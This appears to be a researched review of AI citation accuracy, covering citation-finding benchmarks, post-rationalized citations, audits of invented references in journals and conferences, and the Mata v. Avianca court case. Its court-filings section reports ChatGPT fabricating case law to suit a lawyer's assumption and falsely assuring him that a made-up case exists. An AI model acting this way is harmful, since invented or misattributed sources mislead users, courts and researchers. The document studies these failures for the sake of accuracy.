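1. **The paper exists.** The title should appear in PubMed or another database, and the identifier should lead to that same paper. If several models name the same paper, that is a useful first sign. In Naser's test, 95.6% of the works that at least three models cited were real.
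2. **The details are right.** Copying the authors, journal and year from the database is safer than correcting the chatbot's version, since a correct first author says little about the coauthors.
3. **The source supports the whole claim.** This includes the dose, the timing, the type of patient and the strength of the recommendation. A genuine quote may support only some of these, so the clinician may have to read the surrounding text.
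4. **The advice is current and suits the patient.** An accurate quote can come from an outdated guideline.

The first three checks apply to every reference the clinician relies on. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-5 typically gave eight references per answer. About half of the references were correct in every detail, but only 28 of the 350 answers contained no faulty references. The researchers did not check whether the papers supported the treatment advice, so even those 28 answers may have cited papers that did not.

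## Finding the original source with search: cited papers and earlier proofs

The models in the missing-reference test had to work from memory. Searching a database of papers makes the task easier, and a model that can choose only from the search results cannot invent a paper. It can still fail to find the right paper or choose the wrong one.

Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) built *CiteME*, an early test of whether language models can identify a cited paper from the text that cites it. They hand-picked 130 excerpts from machine learning papers, each citing a single other paper, and removed the citation. People identified the missing paper 69.7% of the time, and language models 4.2–18.5%. The team then built CiteAgent, which let GPT-4o search Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and read what it found before choosing. CiteAgent got 35.3% right, about half the human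 rate.

### Better tools and better models

A year later, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CiteGuard*, gave the agent two further abilities. It could ask for the text surrounding the excerpt, and it could search inside papers instead of only their titles and abstracts. They tried it with five models on the same 130 excerpts:

| System | Found the cited paper |
|---|---|
| CiteAgent with GPT-4o | 35.4% |
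| CiteGuard with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.2% |
| CiteGuard with GPT-4o | 45.1% |
| CiteGuard with Qwen3 | 53.1% |
| CiteGuard with Kimi K2 | 59.7% |
| CiteGuard with DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% |
| People | 69.2% |

The new tools raised GPT-4o's score by about ten points, and replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1 added another 23 points. DeepSeek-R1 then scored about one point below people, a difference of one or two excerpts. CiteGuard gives the human score as 69.2%, slightly below the original figure. On the 23 excerpts that all five models had gotten wrong in a single run, people found only 22% of the papers.

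The near-human score may not carry over to other fields. With Kimi K2, CiteGuard found 55.0% of the papers missing from 20 physics and mathematics excerpts, but only 28.3% of those missing from 20 biomedical excerpts. These samples are very small, and nobody measured how well people do on them.

Much of the same team then trained a small model for the task in *AttriCite* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They gave CiteGuard's search tools to Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights, and had it attempt each of 350 training passages eight times. An attempt earned one point if the model chose the paper that the author had cited and zero otherwise. Training made the successful sequences of searches and choices more likely.

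Training raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from 2025 papers, none of which cited a paper from the training set. GPT-5.4 mini scored 63.7% with the same tools, and Gemma 4 31B scored 72.0%. All the training passages came from computer science, but training also raised accuracy on 143 biomedical passages, from 42.9% to 54.1%, so the model seems to have learned something general about searching.

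These scores are not comparable with CiteME's because the researchers kept a passage only if the cited paper appeared among the top 20 results for at least one search built from the passage's own words. Every paper in the test could therefore be found by search. Searching for a passage's first eight substantive words and taking the top result gave the right paper 35.5% of the time.

The study is most useful for showing where the agents fail. Because a model could choose only a paper that its searches had returned,

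accuracy = share of cited papers that the search returned × share of those that the model chose.

For the model before and after training, this gives

0.5864 × 0.8422 ≈ 0.494 and 0.6812 × 0.8773 ≈ 0.598.

Most of the improvement came from better searching. Even after training, nearly a third of the cited papers never appeared in the search results, so perfect judgement about those results would have raised accuracy only to 68%. GPT-5.4 mini's searches missed 29% of the cited papers.

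### Why one "correct" paper is an imperfect target

Both benchmarks accept only the paper the author cited, though another paper would often fit just as well. One CiteME excerpt describes feeding raw images into a reinforcement learning algorithm through a series of convolutions. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 chose different papers for it, and human assessors accepted both.

In the CiteGuard study, at least two experts judged whether each alternative citation offered evidence as strong as the original's. Counting the alternatives they accepted raised GPT-4o's score from 45.1% to 62.9% and Kimi K2's from 59.7% to 71.6%. The adjusted scores are rough because the experts agreed with each other only 72.7% of the time, but the unadjusted scores clearly understate how often the agents find a usable source.

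An author's citation can also be inaccurate, and Baethge and Jergas found many such errors in medical papers. AttriCite's training would reward a model for repeating one of these errors but not for finding a better paper. Authors often cite a review or a recent application instead of the work that first reported a finding. A model can therefore score perfectly on either benchmark without finding the original source.

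Checking only whether a source supports the statement is also too narrow a test. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer about inertia that cites the script of a science fiction film. The script supports the statement, but a physics book would be a better source. Annotators who reviewed citations from four models kept the existing citation in about two-thirds of their decisions. In 6.9% they deleted a misleading citation, and in 6.7% they added a more credible one from the documents the model already had.

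### Copying the record

After finding the right paper, a model still has to record the authors, title and other details correctly. The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested often got some of these wrong, although they had searched the web for 97.4% of the entries. Consulting more sources did not guarantee better entries. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources per entry and got 46.1% of entries entirely right, while Gemini 3 Flash typically consulted eight and got 53.6% right.

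Rao and Callison-Burch also had a program fetch each paper's official record, which the model then used to revise its entry. This raised the share of entirely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. Revising in a separate step after the search worked best. It made things worse in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% when the model did both in one step.

A more thorough fix is to keep the model from handling the record. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The model interprets a vague request, searches the database and picks a paper, then passes its database key to a program. The program downloads the record and writes it directly to a file, so the model cannot alter a name or leave out a page number.

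Szeider tested this on 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and compared it with two other methods. In one, the model had only web search, and in the other, it searched DBLP but wrote the record itself.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the record | DBLP, program copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
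| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The comparison with web search favors the new method because all 104 papers came from DBLP and its records counted as the correct answers. Comparing the two DBLP columns is fairer, and there copying left no details missing. With web search, the model also "corrected" unfamiliar names, changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad, which direct copying prevents.

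Copying a record does not help when the tool has found the wrong paper. About one request in six still produced an error-free record of a paper the user had not meant. Many of the descriptions fitted several papers, so a tool that asked the user which one they meant would probably do better.

### A real source that does not support the claim

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, had two small Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, citing one document per sentence. Another model judged whether each cited document supported its sentence. It rated 93 of 301 citations (31%) from the smaller model as unsupported, and 107 of 572 (19%) from the larger one. In the paper's example, a model correctly states an adult dose of 100 mg but cites a document that gives 10 mg. Unsupported citations also appear in legal research tools and in the medical answers that SourceCheckup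 examined.

Dassen and colleagues tried to detect these citations from activity inside the model. For the larger model, their best detector caught about 69% of the unsupported citations, but two-thirds of the citations it flagged were fine. That is too many false alarms for most readers to tolerate. The researchers also planted a false citation in their own introduction to show how easily people trust one. They cited Shakespeare's sonnets for a claim about readers' trust, and they reveal this at the end of the paper.

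Automatic checks can also be too strict. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a paper was the right citation for a CiteME excerpt, it never accepted a wrong paper, but it accepted only 16–17% of the right ones when given their abstracts and 36–38% when given their full text.

The problem grows with research agents, which may combine hundreds of web pages into one long report. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to evaluate such reports. They use a program to extract the citations, then check whether each link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. These checks need to be separate because a relevant page with a working link can still contradict the sentence that cites it. Choi and colleagues cite this evaluation when they warn that more searching alone does not guarantee more reliable citations.

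### Citations added after the answer

A citation can pass all these checks and still misrepresent where an answer came from. For example, a model may write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, and only then cite a retrieved page that supports it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this "post-rationalization" in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and report that it may affect up to 57% of citations.

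Their experiment used Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a short phrase from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

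The phrase alone is not evidence for anything, so a model that cites it is probably just matching words. Command R+ cited the altered passage 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but the model had not cited it before, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when the researchers had picked it at random.

The 57% is therefore the share of altered cases in which the citation followed the phrase, counting only the answers that repeated the phrase. It is not the share of ordinary citations that the model added afterwards. It also doesn't show that the model answered from memory, because the model could have read the answer in the right passage and then chosen a citation by matching words. The figure is easy to misattribute to Dassen and colleagues, who cite this work but measured only whether sources supported the claims.

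In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added a control with no planted phrase. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

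This happened for 145 of 1,123 statements (about 13%) on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for only 3% on a set based on other web pages. The lower rates may come from the different model, from allowing only one citation per sentence, or from counting every answer whether or not it repeated the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that a model that switches to citing a passage once the words are in it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

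They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions, unsurprisingly, since the rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited. But the agents had to work from fixed passages, so the result may not apply when they do their own searching.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether models were answering from memory. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original fact had answered from memory rather than from the passages. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to 89–100% of these claims, about as often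 as to claims that came from the passages.

The rate depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5 14B, the rate was 8.5% when they moved the date by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved it by more than a century. The model may have ignored some dates because they were absurd, which is what most users would want. About a quarter of its answers gave both dates and disputed the source. The experiment shows what models do when a passage is wrong, but when the passage and the model's memory agree, an answer may draw on both.

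Abbas and colleagues found that a standard program for checking whether a passage supports a claim could not distinguish the two kinds of answer. They conclude that such checks cannot detect this problem. That is right for ordinary use, where the cited page does support the answer, but less convincing for their experiment. None of the 35 answers that Qwen2.5 7B gave from memory cited a passage containing the date it stated, so a better checker should have caught the mismatch.

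Someone who only wants to verify a fact needs just a page that supports it, wherever the model got the answer. The origin of the answer matters more when deciding who deserves credit for an idea.

### Ten "solved" Erdős problems

GPT-5 found published papers that already contained solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, had listed the ten as open only because he did not know of those papers. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and had made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025).

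Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that GPT-5 had found only existing solutions, but argued that this was still an achievement because the literature is hard to search. He had a point, since GPT-5 found papers that the keeper of the list had missed, and by the standards of CiteME it had done very well. But the announcement wrongly credited GPT-5 with the work of the papers' authors.

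### How mathematicians tell a new proof from an old one

AI systems have since solved many open problems, so a similar announcement today could well be true. A computer proof checker can establish that a proof is correct, but mathematicians have to search the literature to find out whether someone else proved the result first. This is difficult because an earlier proof may use different terms or cover the result as a special case of a more general theorem.

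AI can help search for earlier proofs, but finding none is weak evidence that a result is new. GPT-5.4 mini's searches missed 29% of the cited papers in the AttriCite test, where every paper was findable and the passage gave strong hints about it. Newer models may search better, but an old proof in an obscure journal is harder to find than those papers. Publishing the claim helps because specialists may recognise the result. The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems that separates new solutions from ones already in the literature, and an entry can change when someone finds an older proof.

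If an older proof does turn up, the model may have found it through search, remembered it from training or worked out the result independently. Several kinds of evidence can help to separate these:

- **The argument.** A different route to the result suggests independent work. The same unusual steps or notation suggest copying, although two people can also arrive at the same natural proof.
- **The dates.** A model without search cannot have remembered a proof that appeared after its training ended.
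- **The records.** Search logs show whether the model opened the older paper, and the prompts show whether a person supplied the main idea.

The model's own citations are much weaker evidence. A model that reproduces a proof from its training text may cite nothing, or it may cite a paper it found only afterwards. Searching the training text, as OLMoTrace does for some open models, can reveal copied wording but may miss a rephrased proof. Outsiders cannot search the training text of most leading models.

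An independent proof of a known theorem can still be valuable, especially if it is simpler or uses a new method. The earlier author keeps the credit for proving the theorem first.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Credit is harder to settle when the earlier work is unpublished. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

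A literature search cannot resolve this, because there was no published paper to find. Dated drafts and messages could show what OpenAI's staff had heard and when. The company's training records and its instructions to its agents could show whether any of it reached the model.

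## Non-existent references in published papers

In early 2026, Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. This surprised him, because he works on detecting fabricated papers. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed Nature as the journal, and the DOI did not lead to his preprint. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in Nature, reports that one of the dental paper's authors blamed a chatbot's suggestion, accidentally included during drafting. The journal corrected the reference in March.

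Experiments show how often models invent references, but authors, reviewers and editors can remove them before publication. In May 2026, two teams published large audits of how many remain.

### Two ways to find an invented reference

A reference that a program cannot find may be invented, misspelled or missing from the database. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) flagged 2,950 conference papers because at least one cited title had no close match in the databases they searched. When they checked by hand, they judged that only 295 of those papers contained a hallucinated reference.

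Maxim Topaz's team, which also ran the missing-reference test, used identifiers to separate fabricated references from ordinary errors in open-access papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. For each reference, a program looked up the paper that the identifier belonged to and compared its details with those in the reference. If they differed by more than something harmless, such as a shortened title, the program searched for the reference's title in four databases. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title was in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the system's precision as 91%, so a few hundred of the references it counted as fabricated may be real.

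Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, did not try to classify individual references. They searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove non-academic sources, cleaned up misread titles and looked for the rest in Google Scholar. The titles that still had no match included real works that the search had missed. Because such misses also happened before chatbots, the researchers used the earlier rate as a baseline:

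share of invented references ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before chatbots.

For example, if 100 of every 10,000 references had no match in 2022 and 127 had no match in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 27 in 10,000.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz's team, in The Lancet |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central | 2.5 million from PubMed Central |
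| Period | 2020 to 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million |
| Invented references | About 146,932 in 2025 alone | 4,046 in 2,810 papers over the whole period |

Three of the collections in Zhao's audit consist of preprints, which are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review. In August 2025, the estimated share of invented references in these three was 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). It was 0.27% in PubMed Central. The total for 2025 assumes that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

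Topaz's team also found that papers with at least one fabricated reference became much more common. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had one. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers from early 2026 (up to the seventh week) it was one in 277.

### Why the counts differ so much

Zhao and colleagues included more fields, but that explains little of the difference. They estimate that PubMed Central alone gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz's team found there in more than three years.

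The rates show the gap more clearly. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The team checked about 39 references per paper, so the share was roughly

51.3 / (10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.013%.

Zhao's estimate of 0.27% is about 20 times as high.

The most likely reason is that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed number, which left out nearly a quarter of the 126 million. An invented paper has no PubMed number, so the program could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's number. A model may have supplied that number, or publishing software may have attached the closest match, as a reader suggests in a comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. About 1.1% of the excluded references would have to be invented to close the whole gap, which seems possible.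 Practical Neurology also points out that the team measured how many of its detections were right but not how many fabrications it missed.

Zhao's figure could be too high if authors now cite more recent or unusual works that databases don't yet contain, since the method would count the increase as invented. It could also be too low, because the researchers accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. An invented work that several authors had copied would have passed as real.

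A third count supports the larger estimate. Nature's news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checks to publishers, screened about 4,000 publications from 2025. Journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. Those 65 make up 1.6% of the sample, and the true share could be higher because the journalists did not check the other publications. The Lancet audit found 0.2% among 2025 papers, but the comparison is loose because that audit covered biomedicine and this sample covered all subjects. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate to more than 110,000 affected publications in 2025.

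### The link to AI

Both teams found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024. Topaz's team attributes the timing to publication delays, since chatbots spread in late 2022 and 2023 and journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. But 200 days after ChatGPT's release was June 2023, so the delay explains only part of the gap. The rise also began in mid-2024 among preprints, which don't go through a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it came with newer AI tools that search the web and add citations automatically. This is also a guess, and search usually makes invented references rarer, which counts slightly against it. Authors may instead have begun to leave more of the work to AI.

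Zhao's team found better evidence by using the wording of arXiv abstracts to estimate how much authors relied on AI. Subfields with more AI-like abstracts had more invented references, and individual papers showed the same pattern. The correlation between subfields was 0.44, which would account for about a fifth of the variation. This does not prove that AI invented the references, because authors who use AI to write may also be in more of a hurry. But together with the timing, it makes AI the most likely main cause.

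Topaz's team did not establish a cause. Besides chatbots, it names paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, as a possible cause. In one surgical journal, the same two people co-authored 11 papers in 2025 that contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. The two explanations overlap because paper mills can also use chatbots.

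### Which papers contain them

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. Of the 2,810 papers in the Lancet audit, 2,564 had one or two. Zhao and colleagues also found that the rise came mostly from papers in which less than a tenth of the references were untraceable. They conclude that many authors accept a chatbot's mixture of real and invented references without checking each one.

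Invented references were most common in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers by one author or a small team. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer. By 2025, these authors had largely caught up in how much they published. Less experienced researchers may find it harder to recognise a false title, and a larger team has more people who might notice one.

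In PubMed Central, the 10% of journals with the lowest impact had markedly more invented references than the rest, and the top 10% had markedly fewer. There was no clear trend among the journals in between.

### What review catches

arXiv's volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them or systematically check their references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. These contained invented references far more often than accepted ones did, probably because they had other faults as well. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references got through.

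The researchers also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. That figure covers only papers that journals accepted, and editors do reject some papers over fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Nature that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for this reason. Grounded AI's chief executive says its tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. The company has an interest in selling such checks, but if that is right, publishers stop many invented references by rejecting the whole paper.

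### Who gets the credit

Many invented references name real people. In an example from Nature, a reference to a non-existent review of single-session mental health treatments named a researcher who studies such treatments, along with two of that researcher's real co-authors. The invented DOI also began like the journal's genuine ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared the authors named in invented arXiv references with those in real references from the same month and field. The names in the invented references were 22% less likely to match a known researcher. Those that did match belonged to researchers who had 69% more publications and 58% more citations, and who were more often male, by 6.4 percentage points. This fits the tests with paper titles and quotes, in which models named famous authors more reliably than obscure ones, and white men more reliably than other groups.

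The direct effect on anyone's reputation is probably small, since invented references are well under 1% of the total in most fields. The researchers are more concerned about the real references in the same papers, which also favoured prominent scholars. A chatbot may have recommended those references. But inexperienced authors may also cite well-known names more often without a chatbot, and the researchers did not match the comparison papers for author experience.

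Scholars may never learn that a paper has credited them with work they did not do. Sarah Richardson found out only because the editor of Disability Studies Quarterly wrote to tell her, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

### AI researchers' own conferences

Papers at AI conferences also contain non-existent references, even though AI researchers presumably know that models invent them. Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. The number with at least one hallucinated reference rose from 20 (0.3%) in 2024 to 275 (2.6%) in 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers looked mainly at references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv.

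The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, and reported 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that three to five reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero used a broader definition than the two large audits, because it also counted some citations of real papers to which a model had apparently added or removed authors (Goldman, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, 2026). The NeurIPS board replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author might have asked a model only to format a citation.

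### Bans and rejections

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. His examples included hallucinated references and leftover remarks from a chatbot. 404 Media reports that after the ban, arXiv would accept only those papers by these authors that a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference had already accepted.

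Dietterich published this in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page, as the librarian Aaron Tay points out. arXiv's written policy already made every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, including incorrect references that an AI tool produced. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the ban enforces existing rules. He also described a milder procedure than Dietterich had. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and only some must first submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers. arXiv finds offenders through a detection program and readers' complaints. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

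A non-existent reference is weaker evidence of AI use than a leftover chatbot remark. Sakai and colleagues found an invented paper about attacks on language models listed in Google Scholar, and at least two real papers had cited it. An author could have copied such an entry without using AI. Citing it would still show that the author had not read the cited work, which may justify a penalty, but it would not prove what the arXiv rule requires.

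Several conferences now check references themselves:

- **ICLR 2026** had GPTZero screen more than 700,000 citations in submissions. The tool flagged 9,000 for people to check, and the organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference. They have not disclosed how many there were.
- **ACL 2026** rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted, after experts confirmed that they cited non-existent works. ACL later added that the authors must go through the normal resubmission process.
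- **NeurIPS 2026** told authors that hallucinated citations violate its code of conduct (NeurIPS (2026) sets this out in its handbook).

ACL's decision went against the January recommendation of Sakai and colleagues, who argued that organisers should give authors a checking tool before submission and ask for corrections when a paper contains only a few non-existent references. Their case is strongest for errors that come from a contaminated database, and weaker for authors who let a chatbot write the reference list, since those authors could have found the error by searching for the title.

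### Retract or correct?

At the time of the Lancet audit, more than 98% of the affected papers had received neither a correction nor a retraction. Some had been out for only a few weeks, and many publishers may not have known about the problem.

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, argued in a commentary on the audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They wrote that authors accept responsibility for the entire paper and that retractions might make others check their references more carefully.

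David Resnik, a research ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, disagrees. He told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the reference supports the paper's results. Similarly, Topaz would retract a paper if the invented references were central to its conclusions. He gives the example of a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, in which 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fabricated. He considers a correction more proportionate for one or two incidental references, because many are probably honest mistakes.

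Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked all the references, but the journal's editor still found an invented one that the chatbot had inserted.

The stricter rule would be simple to apply and deter carelessness, but it would remove many papers whose findings are sound. Resnik and Topaz's approach is fairer to those papers, though someone has to judge each case, and editors have been slow to act. A public correction should be the minimum, because other authors may otherwise copy the reference. Resnik and his colleague Mohammad Hosseini also propose treating some cases more severely. They argue that inventing a reference in a review or a study of publications amounts to fabricating data, because the references there can serve as the data. The publisher PLOS points out that misconduct requires intent, which institutions have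 to establish.

### Reviews and clinical guidelines

Review articles, which summarise earlier research, worry Topaz most. In the audit, the fabrication rate was 16.7 per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Topaz warns that fabricated evidence could pass from systematic reviews to the clinical guidelines that draw on them, and then to the doctors who rely on those guidelines.

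Topaz notes that reviews have longer reference lists, so a larger share of them would contain an invented reference even if each reference were equally likely to be invented. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that review authors are more careless.

Fabricated evidence could plausibly reach guidelines, but the audit's counts do not show how often it does. A properly conducted systematic review should exclude a non-existent study, because the reviewers need the study itself to extract its results. A false medical claim could reach guidelines more easily. If a review supports the claim with an invented reference, a guideline author might repeat the claim and cite the review, which does exist.

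### Errors that these audits miss

Both audits looked for nonexistent titles, so they provide little evidence about citations that give the wrong authors for real papers. Yet models often make that mistake, as the missing-reference test showed.

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked the titles and author names in references from papers at four computing conferences. They found no serious errors of either kind in the 2021 papers. In the 353 papers from 2025, they found 38 references whose titles did not exist at the cited place, including some reworded versions of real titles. In 46 references, more than half the authors were wrong. The two groups overlap, but at least eight of the 46 must have had a genuine title, so a search for the title alone would have missed them. None of the papers acknowledged using AI for citations, although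 all four conferences required authors to disclose AI use.

The audits also cannot detect a real paper cited for something it doesn't say. Hosseini calls inaccurate and biased citations of real work the "bigger and more important problem". Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations more common than invented ones and harder to detect. This was probably true before chatbots too, given how often medical papers misreported their sources.

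Better tools may reduce the number of invented references without solving this problem. Tay checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools that cite papers they retrieve. All 100 existed, though some had small errors, such as the wrong year. He did not check whether the papers supported the claims they were cited for.

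## Invented authorities in court filings

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused this time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be a "super search engine".

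Judge Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). ChatGPT gave a general explanation that ended by agreeing with him but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Each request contained an assumption that the model should have challenged, as does the question "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?"

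Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca checked it for style and grammar but did not read any of the cases.

### Opinions that no judge wrote

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Peer reviewers seldom look up every reference in a paper, but an opposing lawyer has a good reason to. Castel also searched, could not find several of the cases, and ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz put together excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and LoDuca submitted them under oath.

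One invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real judges, one of whom sat on a different court. It began as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turned into a complaint by Anish Varghese, who had missed a flight because of overbooking. Its citation led to an unrelated case. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

The *Varghese* opinion also cited other cases. Some did not exist, and two had the names of real cases but the wrong citations. Others were real and correctly cited but did not contain the quoted words or support the point. One of these, *In re Rimstat*, was cited as a bankruptcy case but is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct.

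Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* but could not find it. He testified that he thought a missing case might be unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases.

In June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 and to write to Mata and to every judge falsely credited with writing an invented opinion. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after Avianca raised the problem. If they had admitted the problem in March or April, he wrote, the record "would look quite different".

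### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, called *AI Hallucination Cases*. On 17 May 2026 it listed 1,455 decisions. By 10 October it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company that analysed the list. It grew by about five decisions a day between those dates. The United States accounted for 1,492 of the entries, and people without a lawyer were responsible for 885 of those. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October.

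Charlotin includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the opposing party is normally not enough, though he makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

He sorts most of the errors into three categories, which Burton defines in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*. The table shows how often each appears in 50 entries that Charlotin lists for 4 to 17 November 2025. The counts overlap because many filings contained more than one kind of error.

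| Category | Meaning | Entries out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The case, law or document does not exist | 39 |
| False quotes | The quoted words are invented, inaccurate or credited to the wrong source | 15 |
| Misrepresented | The source does not support the point | 21 |

Eleven of the 50 entries record no fabricated source, so checking that each source existed would have found nothing wrong with those filings. The entries cover only two weeks, and the shares may have changed since. But much of the trouble in *Mata* also came from real cases. Charlotin counts ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations there, and Castel found that only one of the real authorities in the March filing fully supported the point it was cited for.

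### What the count leaves out

The number of entries depends on much more than how often people file invented authorities:

entries = faulty filings × share noticed × share discussed in a decision × share that reach Charlotin.

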